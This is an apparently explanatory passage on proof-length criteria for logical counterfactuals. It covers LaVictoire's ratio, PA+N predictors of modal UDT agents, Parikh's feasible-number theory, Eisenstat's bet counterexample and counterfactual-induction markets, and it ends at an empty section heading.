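A polynomial change means that the new length is at most some fixed polynomial of the old one, in both directions. Even this can reverse a verdict under Garrabrant's provisional standard of "half as long". If the polynomial is x², proofs of 1,000 and 10,000 symbols could become proofs of 10,000 and 5,000 symbols. A stricter threshold could require the longer proof to have more than 2^x symbols, where x is the length of the shorter one. A polynomial change could not then reverse a verdict once the proofs were long enough. Similarly, removing cuts could not reverse a verdict if the threshold grew faster than the increase in proof length that removing them can cause. A computable threshold can therefore guard against these changes of format, but not against new axioms.

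*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that the shortest first-order derivation of Boolos's inference without cut has on the order of f(5, 5) steps. Lemmas can shorten it by a tower of exponentials, but f(5, 5) is so large that a first-order proof with lemmas would still be far too long to write down.

Counting lines is less predictable. If we add Con(PA) to PA, we can prove Con_PA(n) for every n in the same number of lines, since only the number we substitute changes. Richard Statman and Buss showed that such cases are common in theories with finitely many axiom schemas. Adding a sentence that such a theory neither proves nor refutes lets us prove infinitely many of its theorems within some fixed number of lines, although no fixed number was enough before. Line counts also depend on small choices in the axioms. Buss mentions formulations of PA in which every true sum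 and product is an axiom. There, 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one line, and so does the product of two numbers with a thousand digits each.

### Optimal proof systems

If one proof system had the shortest proofs, up to a polynomial, it would be an obvious choice for measuring length. *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories* (Krajíček and Pudlák, 1989) studies this possibility for *tautologies*, which are formulas built from variables using "and", "or" and "not" that are true whatever the truth values of the variables. A proof system S is *optimal* if, for every other system T, there is a polynomial p such that any tautology with a proof of n symbols in T has a proof of at most p(n) symbols in S.

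Krajíček and Pudlák proved that an optimal system exists if and only if some true theory T with finitely many axioms meets this condition: for each consistent theory S with finitely many axioms, T proves "S has no contradiction of length n or less" in a number of symbols polynomial in n. They conjectured that no such T exists.

The question is still open. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, discusses a related conjecture of Pudlák's that a theory S never has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S+Con(S). A proof of this conjecture would show that no optimal proof system exists. It would also show that NP ≠ coNP, meaning that no proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, and therefore that P ≠ NP. By contrast, Monroe shows that many theories S with finitely many axioms have polynomial-length proofs of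 the bounded consistency of S+φ for any new axiom φ such that a weak arithmetic proves that S+φ is consistent if S is.

Suppose an optimal system did exist, and φ and ψ were quantifier-free statements about a finite circuit. We could then measure proof lengths in that system. No stronger system would have proofs more than polynomially shorter, so adding axioms would not eliminate a large enough gap. But "half as long" would still be too weak a standard, and the verdict could still conflict with what people think would follow.

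An optimal system for tautologies would not help for arithmetic in general, because Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem also applies to whatever theory we choose in place of PA. It would not resolve Eisenstat's bounded example either. Krajíček and Pudlák count a proof of Con_PA(n) as short if its length is polynomial in n, and PA already has such proofs. Eisenstat's counterexample depends on the difference between n and log n, which does not affect whether a proof counts as short by this standard.

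### Predicting an agent with PA+100

Consistency axioms might still settle the cases the conjecture was meant for, namely what agents would get if they acted differently. PA+N is PA strengthened N times, each time by an axiom that the previous system is consistent, so PA+1 is PA+Con(PA). The forum post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines whether adding enough of these axioms makes it possible to predict a proof-based agent.

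The agent searches in the same order as Fallenstein's, from the best outcome to the worst with action 1 first, but it uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. The advantage, according to a comment on the post, is that the later systems can prove that the earlier searches failed, because their axioms include the consistency of the earlier systems.

Suppose a predictor checks, for each action, whether PA+m proves that this agent takes it, where m is larger than the number of searches. For problems whose payoff is a simple function of the action and these predictions, LaVictoire had conjectured that PA+m always proves which action the agent takes, and that the agent always chooses the best action, assuming that the predictor is correct. The post refutes both claims.

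In the first problem, action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA+m proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose PA+1 proved that action 1 pays 10. The agent would take action 1, and PA+m would have to prove the falsehood that it takes action 2. Since PA+m proves only truths, the first search fails.
2. The next two searches also fail. The fourth finds a proof that action 2 pays 5, so the agent takes action 2.
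3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA+m has a model in which PA+m is inconsistent. In this model, PA+m proves everything, including that the agent takes action 2. PA+1 can verify the proof, so in the model it proves that action 1 pays 10.
4. In the model, the agent's first search therefore succeeds and the agent takes action 1. So PA+m does not prove that the agent takes action 2, although it does.

The second problem swaps the payoffs of action 1, so that it now gives 0 if PA+m proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10. But if the agent's first search found a proof in PA+1 that action 1 gives 10, the agent would take action 1. PA+1 would then prove that the agent takes action 1 and that PA+m does not prove that it takes action 2. PA+1 would thus prove that PA+m is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The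 search therefore fails, and the agent ends up taking action 2 for a payoff of 5.

Increasing m doesn't help, because each problem can refer to whatever system the predictor uses. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests instead giving the predictor all true statements up to a certain level of logical complexity as axioms. No program could list these axioms, so none could reliably recognise proofs in the system. The proof-length criterion would also be of little use there, because the negation of a false φ may be an axiom, which refutes φ in one line. LaVictoire's repair of the conjecture adds only consistency axioms, which leave many false premises without a short refutation.

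## LaVictoire's ratio of proof lengths

LaVictoire worked out his repair with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. Unlike Garrabrant's conjecture, the repair adds consistency axioms before comparing proof lengths and gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Let S be a list of axioms that includes the false premise. The number for a statement φ is

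ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ)).

LaVictoire's ratio is high when φ is much easier to prove from S than to disprove. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* interprets it as the "probability" that φ would hold if the axioms in S were true. If the shortest proof of φ has 50 symbols and the shortest disproof has 10,000, the ratio is 10,000/10,050, or about 0.995. The ratio is 1 if S proves φ but not ¬φ, and 0 if S proves ¬φ but not φ. If S proves neither, the ratio is undefined. LaVictoire suggests limiting the length of the proofs and then raising the limit, which gives 1/2.

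The ratio uses the same information as Garrabrant's comparison. We can turn a proof of ψ that uses φ as an axiom into a proof of φ → ψ with little change in length. The score of ψ therefore depends on the length of the proof of φ → ¬ψ relative to that of φ → ψ. Garrabrant's provisional standard of "half as long" corresponds to a score of 2/3.

### The revived conjecture

Suppose that an agent A() does not take action a, and we want to know what payoff it would have received if it had. LaVictoire's S consists of PA+N and the premise A() = a. He conjectured that, once N is large enough, the correct answers are the outcomes u for which "U() = u" has a high score. In particular, if PA+N has a short proof of "A() = a → U() = u" and no comparably short refutation of "A() = a", then u should be the only outcome for which this holds, and it should be the payoff that the agent would have received.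 LaVictoire was not very confident this was true as stated, but he hoped that we would at least learn something about logical counterfactuals from a counterexample.

The conjecture covers only *modal* agents and problems, which are programs we can describe completely using "and", "or", "not", statements about the action and the outcome, and statements that PA or some PA+n proves something. An agent's description may mention actions and outcomes only inside the statements about provability, so the agent can reason about its environment but cannot run it. Fallenstein's problem and the unbounded form of Eisenstat's bet are both modal.

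LaVictoire chose these programs because, for a large enough N, PA+N settles what they do and refutes every action that the agent does not take. Adding such an action as an axiom makes S inconsistent, so S proves every statement and only the lengths of the proofs can distinguish the outcomes. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* does not contradict this. A predictor that uses PA+m fails on its problems because their payoffs refer to PA+m, whereas LaVictoire fixes the problem before choosing N.

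He also limits the claim to an outside observer's judgements about an agent. An agent that chose its actions by calculating ν would not be a modal program, and LaVictoire makes no prediction about how it would behave.

### Eisenstat's bet again

In PA, ν gives a payoff of 0 the highest possible score and a payoff of 10 the lowest. When Con(PA) is added as an axiom, S is inconsistent and proves both payoffs, but the proof of 0 is longer because it uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. LaVictoire concludes that a payoff of 10 now has a score close to 1, and a payoff of 0 has a score close to 0.

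LaVictoire does not calculate the lengths. If the short proof had 2,000 symbols and the shortest disproof 50,000, the score of 10 would be about 0.96. A reader pointed out that people often add important theorems to the facts they start from, which makes such contradictions easier to notice. If we added the formal version of Gödel's theorem as an axiom, the proof that the payoff is 0 might shrink to 4,000 symbols. The score of 10 would then fall to about 0.67, even though the new axiom is already a theorem of PA.

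LaVictoire says that the same reasoning works for Fallenstein's problem, in which action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. He leaves out the details, but we can fill them in. Suppose that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1.

1. If PA proved that the agent does not take action 1, then by explosion it would prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome.
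2. The agent's first search looks for exactly this proof. PA could check that the search succeeds, so it would also prove that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA would then be inconsistent, contrary to the supposition.
4. So PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, and action 1 gives the best outcome.

The argument for the worst outcome relies on Löb's theorem and is longer than the argument for the best outcome. The gap in length is probably narrower than for Eisenstat's bet, since the argument for the best outcome also has to include reasoning about the agent's search.

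### How far the scores behave like probabilities

Let K be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S. For these calculations, LaVictoire assumes that getting from a contradiction to any other statement adds 1 to the length, which amounts to measuring length in lines. Every statement then has a proof of length at most K + 1, and no proof is shorter than 1, so every score lies between 1/(K + 2) and (K + 1)/(K + 2).

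If S yields a contradiction in 10 lines, no statement can score above 11/12 or below 1/12. If the contradiction takes 10,000 lines, scores can come within about 0.0001 of 0 or 1. LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say fairly confidently what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because its proof is so long, but it is hard to say much about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

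If we measure proofs in symbols, even an axiom can score only slightly above 1/2 if it is long. Suppose that φ is an axiom with a million symbols and that S yields a contradiction in 10,000. Proving φ takes a million symbols, because the proof has to contain φ. Disproving it takes about 10,000 more, so the two lengths are nearly equal.

The scores of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, as probabilities should. The probability of φ must also equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ". LaVictoire finds that the scores approximately meet this second condition when φ, ψ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than K. If that proof has length n, the error is at most a fixed multiple of n/K.

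The reason is easy to see when φ is the statement with the short proof. Its disproof has length at least about K − n, so φ scores close to 1. Once we have proved φ, proving or disproving "φ and ψ" takes about as much work as proving or disproving ψ. So "φ and ψ" and "φ and ¬ψ" score about as much as ψ and ¬ψ, whose scores add up to 1.

When no short proof is available, the condition can fail. Suppose that φ has a proof of length K/2 and that another statement θ has a proof of length K/3. Suppose also that the two proofs have nothing in common with each other or with the contradiction, so that the only way to disprove φ or θ is to derive the contradiction first. For K = 6,000, and leaving out a few routine steps, the lengths are as follows:

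| Statement | Shortest proof | Shortest disproof | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 3,000 | 6,000 | 2/3 |
| φ and θ | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6/11 |
| φ and not θ | 6,000 | at least 2,000 | at least 1/4 |

The two parts together score at least 6/11 + 1/4, or about 0.80, while φ scores only 0.67. LaVictoire assumes that statements this independent exist but does not construct any. He did not know whether the failure could be used against his conjecture.

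The totals can be much further from 1 when there are many alternatives. Suppose that finding the last digit of some number takes a very long computation, but that S leads to an unrelated contradiction much sooner. For each of the ten possible digits, the shortest proof and the shortest disproof both use the contradiction, so each digit scores about 1/2 and the ten scores add up to about 5.

A score of 1/2 can also leave a decision problem without an answer. One reader asked about *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the player. In the formulation discussed, the predictor fills the closed box only if "the player takes one box" can be proved within a limited number of steps. Adding that statement as an axiom does not supply such a proof from the original axioms. The reply was a guess that a full box and an empty box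 would both score about 1/2.

### At most one likely outcome

The conjecture needs only the weaker property that two different payoffs never both get a high score for the same action. A comment on the post proves a version of this. Let x be the length of the shortest proof from S that the payoff is u, y the corresponding length for u′, and e the length of the shortest proof that u and u′ are different numbers. We can again ignore a few routine steps.

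1. The three proofs together yield a contradiction, so x + y + e ≥ K.
2. The longer of x and y is therefore at least (K − e)/2.
3. No disproof needs to be longer than about K. So the payoff with the longer proof scores at most K / (K + (K − e)/2), which equals 2K / (3K − e).

When e is small compared with K, this limit is about 2/3. Two incompatible payoffs therefore cannot both score much above 2/3, the score that corresponds to "half as long".

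We can tighten this limit. Step 3 allows the disproof of a payoff to be as long as K, but we can also disprove u by adding a further length e to a proof that the payoff is u′. So u scores at most (y + e)/(x + y + e), and u′ scores at most (x + e)/(x + y + e). These scores sum to at most 1 + e/K. For payoffs that are easy to tell apart, like 0 and 10, the sum is little more than 1, so at most one of the scores can be clearly above 1/2.

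The limit becomes weaker when the payoffs are hard to compare, for example when u and u′ are outputs of two long computations. Otherwise, the limit guarantees that the method picks at most one payoff for each action, but that payoff can still be wrong.

### Parikh's almost consistent theories

The revived conjecture relies on short proofs from inconsistent axioms. Logicians had already studied theories in which such proofs are trustworthy. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) starts from a passage by Paul Bernays about the number 67^(257^729). We can describe this number in a few symbols, but nobody could ever write out all its digits, so it is unclear what it means to say that its numeral exists.

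Parikh added a new property F to PA, where F(x) means that x is a *feasible* number, roughly one that people could actually reach. Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, lists the axioms:

- 0 is feasible, and if x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- Sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible.
- Every number smaller than a feasible number is feasible, and so is any number equal to one.
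- θ is not feasible, where θ is a fixed expression for some enormous number.

The theory is inconsistent. Starting from 0, we can show that 1 is feasible, then 2, and so on until we reach θ. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, but removing all the grains does. Induction would shorten the argument to a few lines, but Parikh does not allow induction on formulas containing F, as Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*.

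Any proof of a contradiction therefore has to be long if θ is large enough, even though the contradiction itself is easy to imagine. The message *unsurveyability*, sent to the mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, calls theories of this kind practically consistent and gives the length of such a proof as more than about 2^1000, which is too long for anyone to write down.

Parikh proved something stronger. If B is a statement of ordinary arithmetic that doesn't contain F, and the new theory has a proof of B that is short enough compared with the value of θ, then PA already proves B. This condition is severe, because a short proof can use lemmas to show that extremely large numbers are feasible. The value of θ has to be larger than any fixed number of repeated exponentials of the proof's length, and Carbone shows that Parikh's bound is the best possible.

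The false axiom can even be useful in such a proof. Suppose we have a short proof that some large number t is feasible. Every number below a feasible number is also feasible, and θ is not feasible, so θ must be larger than t. This argument compares the two numbers without calculating θ, and its conclusion is true provided the proof is short enough. Carbone points out that such a proof contains no hidden construction of θ from which one could recover an ordinary proof in PA.

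The ratio ν works very well in Parikh's theory. If an arithmetical statement B has a short proof there, ¬B has no short proof, since otherwise PA would prove both. B therefore scores close to 1, and B is true.

Parikh's guarantee that theorems with short proofs are true cannot extend to LaVictoire's systems. Parikh's false assumption concerns a new property that appears nowhere else in arithmetic, while LaVictoire's, "A() = a", is itself a false statement of arithmetic. The system proves it in one line, so some theorems with short proofs are false. The revived conjecture needs such theorems to be what *would* be true if the assumption held, and Parikh's theorem does not establish that.

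### A theory with a short contradiction

LaVictoire admits a limit in the other direction. Naive set theory, which mathematicians used in the late nineteenth century, assumes that every property determines a set. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Proving the contradiction takes only a few lines, yet mathematicians had reasoned mostly sensibly from the theory's axioms before anyone noticed it.

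The ratio does not reflect this success. For example, the Cantor–Bernstein theorem states that two sets have the same size if each can be matched one-to-one with part of the other. Its usual proof is longer than Russell's derivation of a contradiction, so the shortest way to formally prove either the theorem or its negation in naive set theory is to derive the contradiction first. Both score about 1/2, although mathematicians had good reason to believe only the theorem.

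A reader suggested measuring the distance to a statement by how long a particular method of searching for proofs takes to reach it. People were slow to find Russell's contradiction, so their distance to it was large, and ordinary theorems would score well on this measure. But the scores would depend on who is reasoning, so the standard would not be objective.

### A bet on an unrelated statement

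Short contradictions only limit what we can learn from the ratio, but an example Eisenstat gave in the comments on LaVictoire's post shows that its high scores can be wrong. The example uses *soundness* axioms, written Sound(PA), which state for every arithmetical sentence S that if PA proves S, then S is true. They imply Con(PA), since 0 = 1 is false.

Choose a large number L and a sentence X such that neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than L in PA+Sound(PA). X can be true or false, and the system need not settle it at all. One plausible choice is "the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1", since nobody knows a short way to prove or refute this. U() returns the payoff:

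- If A() = a and X is true, return 10.
- If A() = a and X is false, return 0.
- If A() is anything else, return 5.

A() returns the agent's action:

- If PA has a proof of "A() = a → U() = 10" shorter than L, return a.
- Otherwise, return b.

The agent can thus bet on X or take a safe 5, and it takes the 5. If its search succeeded, PA could check the proof and conclude that A() = a and U() = 10, so X would have a proof not much longer than L. We rule this out by choosing an X that has no proof that short.

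Since X decides whether the bet pays, one would expect the agent to have received 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. But PA+Sound(PA), with "A() = a" as an extra axiom, quickly proves that the payoff is 10:

1. A() = a, by the extra axiom.
2. By the code of A, PA has a proof of "A() = a → U() = 10".
3. By soundness, that implication is true.
4. So U() = 10.

The proof doesn't depend on whether X is true, so it is equally short whether X is true, false or undecidable. Increasing L lengthens it only by the few symbols needed to write the larger number. But a proof that the payoff is 0 would also prove ¬X. Eisenstat argues that if X has nothing to do with the decision, this system should have no short proof of ¬X either, so any proof that the payoff is 0 should have a length at least comparable to L.

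If L is a billion and the proof that the payoff is 10 has 100,000 symbols, the payoff of 10 scores about 0.9999. The system also proves X almost immediately, since the payoff is 10 only if X is true. By the revived conjecture's standard, the digit of π would have been 1 if the agent had bet on it, whatever the digit really is.

Eisenstat describes the step about ¬X as intuitive, but it requires more than the condition he states. Suppose X is the statement that PA+Sound(PA) is consistent. PA+Sound(PA) is sound, so it neither proves nor refutes X. But it does prove that PA does not prove X, because X implies Con(PA), which PA cannot prove by Gödel's theorem. It therefore also proves that A does not take the bet, and the length of that proof hardly depends on L. For this X, the score of 10 does not approach 1 as L grows. The counterexample needs an X for which it is hard to prove even that PA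 has no short proof of X. The digit of π seems to be such a case, but nobody has proved this.

### Soundness, consistency and modal programs

Eisenstat presented this as a counterexample to a stronger version of the conjecture, because LaVictoire's PA+N contains only consistency axioms. A consistent system can prove falsehoods, so step 3 does not follow from Con(PA) in general. It does follow when X says that every number has some property that PA can check for each particular number. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. The argument in PA+Con(PA) runs as follows:

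1. Suppose that A() = a. By the code of A, PA proves "A() = a → U() = 10".
2. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that A() = a. It therefore proves U() = 10, and with it X.
3. Suppose that X is false. Then some number lacks the property, and PA can prove this by checking that number. So PA proves ¬X.
4. PA would then prove both X and ¬X. Since PA is consistent, X is true, and U() = 10.

This proof is also short, and its length depends on L only through the symbols needed to write L. It works for the digit of π too, because PA can refute a false claim about the digit by computing it. So bets of this kind are still a problem for the conjecture when soundness is replaced with consistency.

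It does matter for some other sentences. If X says that *some* number has a checkable property, a PA proof of X does not guarantee that X is true, even if PA is consistent. For example, PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves the false statement that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1.

The restriction to modal programs is a better defence. The language that describes these programs can express that PA proves something, but it can't express that PA has a proof shorter than L, or refer to π or Goldbach's conjecture. In a modal problem, X would have to be replaced by a combination of statements about provability and consistency. PA+N settles every such combination once N is large enough, usually quickly, because the relevant consistency statements are among its axioms. Eisenstat's example therefore does not refute the conjecture as LaVictoire worded it.

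However, this leaves the conjecture with little use. LaVictoire restricted it to modal programs because they were well specified, and hoped that success there would lead to a more general version. Real programs have limits on their searches and face questions that nobody can answer quickly, and the counterexample requires only these two conditions. LaVictoire accepted the counterexample, and his post now begins with a note that this version of the conjecture fails too.

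### Whether 10 is the right answer

One commenter was not persuaded that the verdict is wrong. The agent takes the bet only if PA has a short proof that the bet pays 10, so if it takes the bet, X has a short proof. The commenter therefore thought that a payoff of 10 clearly follows from the premise, and did not mind that no counterfactual described the case in which X is false.

The same commenter then noticed that this is backward inference, which had already caused trouble in Eisenstat's first example. One alternative is to replace every copy of the agent's code in U with the action a and run the result. The payoff would then be 10 or 0 depending on X, as intuition suggests. But the environment may also contain a second program with different code that bases its choice on the same mathematical facts. Replacing the agent's code doesn't change the second program's choice, even if the two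 programs always act alike.

To connect such programs, one has to infer something about mathematics from what the first program does. The commenter thought this requires reasoning backwards from an action for at least a short distance, so they still considered the proof-length conjecture the best available candidate for objective counterfactuals.

This position is harder to hold when there are two opposing bets. Suppose one agent can bet that the digit of π is 1, and another agent of the same design can bet that it is 0. Both take the safe 5 instead. The ratio gives a score near 1 both to the claim that the first agent would have won and to the claim that the second would have won, even though one of them was offered a losing bet. The commenter can reply that each supposition gives different information about the digit, so the two claims describe different situations. But the scores don't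 help anyone decide which agent passed up a good bet. If we suppose that both agents bet, the system quickly proves that the digit is both 1 and 0, and the scores move towards the middle.

Eisenstat later said there was nothing deep about his counterexample, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. He mentioned undecidable statements and hard problems in propositional logic as other sources. He saw LaVictoire's proposal as an attempt to make precise a connection between how easy a fact is to establish and how few other facts it depends on. The digit of π is very hard to establish but does not depend on what the agent does.

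## Prices set by the length of disproofs

LaVictoire's scores would make poor betting odds. If ten possible digits each score 1/2, someone who buys a bet that pays one dollar on each digit spends 5 dollars and gets 1 dollar back. *Counterfactual induction*, a method published in two forum posts, also uses proof lengths to judge false premises, but it is designed to find prices that nobody can exploit. The first post defines what a statement is worth under a false premise. The second, *counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, describes a market that sets prices accordingly.

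### A market in mathematical statements

The method builds on *logical induction*, which treats logical uncertainty as a betting problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market where a share of a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders, which are programs with limited computing time, buy and sell shares. If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on every new share. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, though they consider their algorithm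 impractical.

If a program can quickly list a series of refutable statements, a logical inductor's market learns to price later ones close to zero, even when their refutations are too long for its theorem prover to have found.

Counterfactual induction avoids using conditional prices to judge what would follow from a premise. The conditional price of ψ is the price of "the premise and ψ" divided by the price of the premise. Counterfactual induction avoids this ratio partly because the market may price a false premise very low long before anyone refutes it. If the premise costs 0.0001 dollars, raising the price of "the premise and ψ" from zero to 0.00005 dollars moves the conditional price from 0 to 1/2. Traders can do this very cheaply, and the known theorems establish little about conditional prices on such unlikely premises.

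Second, people do not seem to reason this way. Someone who wonders how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and asks what pencils would cost, rather than estimating the probability of both the shortage and a given price and dividing it by the probability of the shortage.

Counterfactual induction therefore has a separate set of prices for each premise. For decisions, Benson-Tilsen similarly gives traders a possible action as an input and computes separate beliefs for each action.

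### What a share is worth

Shares that depend on a false premise cannot pay out according to what happens when the premise comes true, so their value has to come from somewhere else. As before, the axioms S include the false premise, and K is the length of the shortest contradiction from S, but S is now a finite list. Write K(φ) for the corresponding length after adding φ to S. The first attempt at a value is

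V(φ) = K(φ) / K.

If S alone yields a contradiction in 10,000 symbols, and S together with φ yields one in 50, then φ has a value of 50/10,000, or 0.005. Deriving a contradiction from S and φ takes about as long as disproving φ from S, so statements with short disproofs have low values. If S is consistent, the length for S alone is infinite, so φ has a value of 0 if S refutes it, and an undefined value if S does not, because both lengths are then infinite.

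The ratio also fails when φ is unrelated to S. Adding either φ or ¬φ does not shorten the contradiction, so both are worth 1 and their values sum to 2. This would allow prices to fluctuate forever. Suppose the price of φ swings between 70 and 30 cents while the price of ¬φ does the opposite. A trader can bet against each statement when it costs 70 cents, receiving its price and paying out its value. If the values sum to 1, the trader receives 1.40 dollars, pays out 1 dollar and is guaranteed a profit, so prices that nobody can exploit must eventually settle. If both statements are worth 1, the trader pays out 2 dollars and loses 60 cents.

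The final definition therefore treats the ratio only as an upper limit. A *valuation* V gives every statement a value from 0 to 1 such that:

1. V(φ) is at most K(φ)/M, where M is a corrected version of K.
2. Propositionally equivalent statements have the same value. Statements are *propositionally equivalent* if S allows us to derive each from the other using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
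3. V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
4. V(S) = 1, where S stands for all its axioms joined by "and".
5. V(φ or ψ) is at most V(φ) + V(ψ). This is called *subadditivity*.

Condition 3 stops the swings, but it can be met only if the upper limits for φ and ¬φ add up to at least 1. To ensure this, the method counts lengths so that if φ leads to a contradiction in m symbols and ψ leads to one in n symbols, "φ or ψ" leads to one in at most m + n symbols. This is proof by cases, ignoring the symbols needed to combine the cases. If M is 10,000, K(φ) is 2,000 and K(¬φ) is 9,000, then φ is worth at most 0.2 and ¬φ at most 0.9, so φ is worth between 0.1 and 0.2. If φ is unrelated to S, both limits are 1 and φ can have any value, whereas LaVictoire's ratio would give it 1/2.

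Condition 2 prevents another certain profit. Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent but far longer than the shortest contradiction from S. The limits then allow φ and ¬ψ to be worth 10 cents each. If the market gives equivalent statements equal prices, φ and ¬ψ together cost 1 dollar. A trader who bets against both receives 1 dollar and pays out 20 cents.

The corrected denominator M is necessary because equivalences can have long proofs. Suppose that ψ is equivalent to ¬φ, that φ and ψ each yield a contradiction in 1,000 symbols, and that K is 10,000 because a contradiction from S alone has to establish the equivalence first. Dividing by K would limit both values to 0.1, but conditions 2 and 3 require them to sum to 1. M is therefore the length of the shortest contradiction from S after adding any one statement that follows from S by propositional logic, without counting the symbols needed to prove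 it. In this example, we can add "φ or ψ" and reach a contradiction by cases in 2,000 symbols. M is then at most 2,000, so each limit is at least 0.5.

A commenter objected that every statement follows from an inconsistent S, so the free statement could be a contradiction, which would make M tiny. The author answered that only what follows by the rules of propositional logic counts, and that the method excludes premises from which those rules alone produce a contradiction. "8,051 is prime" is still allowed alongside the usual axioms of arithmetic, because refuting it means applying general axioms to particular numbers. The commenter then pointed out that K(φ)/M is at least 1 for every φ that follows from S by propositional logic, but this is harmless because V never exceeds 1 by definition.

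Condition 4 ensures that the premises hold when we suppose them. Condition 5 reflects proof by cases, since a disproof of φ and a disproof of ψ combine to give a disproof of "φ or ψ".

These conditions give largely the same results as the proof-length criterion. If S proves φ in about 50 symbols and M is 10,000, then the price of ¬φ is at most about 0.005, and the price of φ is at least about 0.995.

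### Whether all five conditions can hold

The original proposal expressed fair confidence that a suitable valuation always exists, but showed only that the first four conditions are compatible, and invited counterexamples. The last four are also compatible, since we can give a value of 1/2 to every statement that propositional logic neither proves nor refutes from S. Any difficulty must therefore come from combining the proof-length limits with subadditivity.

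The counting rule for proof by cases seems to be enough to resolve this. Take a finite number of basic statements and everything we can build from them with "and", "or" and "not":

1. Give each statement the lowest limit that condition 1 sets for it or for anything it propositionally implies, but never more than 1. Give propositional contradictions the value 0. The counting rule ensures that these values are subadditive and that S is worth 1.
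2. Lower the values as far as possible while keeping S at 1, preserving subadditivity, and never valuing a statement above one that it implies.
3. Suppose that φ and ¬φ still sum to more than 1. We could then lower φ to 1 − V(¬φ) and limit every other statement θ to this new value plus the value of "θ and not φ". The requirements in step 2 would still hold, so the values were not yet as low as possible.
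4. So φ and ¬φ sum to at most 1. By subadditivity they also sum to at least 1, because "φ or not φ" is worth 1.

The resulting values meet all five conditions. Equivalent statements have equal values because each implies the other.

### Four exclusive events

A valuation need not be a probability distribution. Suppose exactly one of four events must occur, and the statement "one of these events occurs" has value 1/2 for every set of one, two or three of them. Condition 3 holds because the values for each set and for the set of remaining events add up to 1. Subadditivity holds because the values of any two of these statements add up to 1. The proof-length limits allow these values if, for example, the shortest contradiction from S is unrelated to the four events.

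| Events in each set | Number of sets | Total value | Total price under any probability distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the market's prices formed a probability distribution, a trader could buy a share of each single event for 1 dollar in total and receive 2 dollars. Betting against all four sets of three events is the same trade: the trader takes in 3 dollars and pays out 2. The first post describes the trader as buying shares in the sets of three, but buying them would lose 1 dollar. The follow-up removes the ambiguity by defining every trade as a bet against a statement.

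To avoid this loss, the market has to allow prices that are not probabilities. The forum post *market logic i* explains that logical induction produces approximate probabilities only because it assumes classical logic. In ordinary logical induction, exactly one of the four shares would pay out, so their total value would always be 1. In this market, their values depend on the lengths of disproofs and can add up to more than 1.

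This makes the prices awkward to use in decisions. Suppose an agent would receive 0, 10, 20 or 30 dollars depending on which of four events occurs, and each event has a price of 1/2. Multiplying each payoff by its price and adding the results gives 30 dollars, the highest possible payoff, although nothing suggests that the best event is certain.

### Finding prices that no bet can beat

In *counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, a theorem prover searches for proofs of contradiction from finite lists of axioms. It reports the length of each proof it finds and, for lists where it has found none, how far it has searched. These reports give provisional upper limits on values. A trader bets against a statement φ under a list S by receiving the price of φ under S and paying out its value. Backing φ is the same as betting against ¬φ, so the market needs only one kind of bet.

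As in logical induction, the algorithm combines the traders into a single "supertrader". The supertrader's bets depend on the prices, which the algorithm must choose in response to those bets. By the main theorem, suitable prices exist if the bets change continuously with the prices. At these prices, the supertrader cannot profit under any permitted valuation. The prices also satisfy conditions 3 to 5, and no statement is priced above one it propositionally implies.

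Any list of prices leads the supertrader to make certain bets, and the proof looks for a list that would bring it no more money from those bets than any other list would. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such list exists. A valuation that respects implication is also a possible price list, so at these prices the supertrader has to pay out at least as much as it receives. A brute-force search can find prices close enough to these to leave it only a tiny possible profit.

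The post defers a lemma linking these valuations to valuations that only have to give equivalent statements equal values. The lemma follows quickly from the conditions. If φ propositionally implies ψ, then "ψ or not φ" has value 1. Subadditivity then gives V(ψ) + V(¬φ) ≥ 1. By condition 3, this means V(ψ) ≥ V(φ), so every permitted valuation respects implication.

The author acknowledges in the comments that several price lists may work on the same day. The theorem shows that suitable prices exist, but the post leaves for later the question of what information they come to reflect over time. For example, the post does not establish that prices reflect patterns before the theorem prover finds them, which is one of the main attractions of logical induction.

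### Eisenstat's bet as a market price

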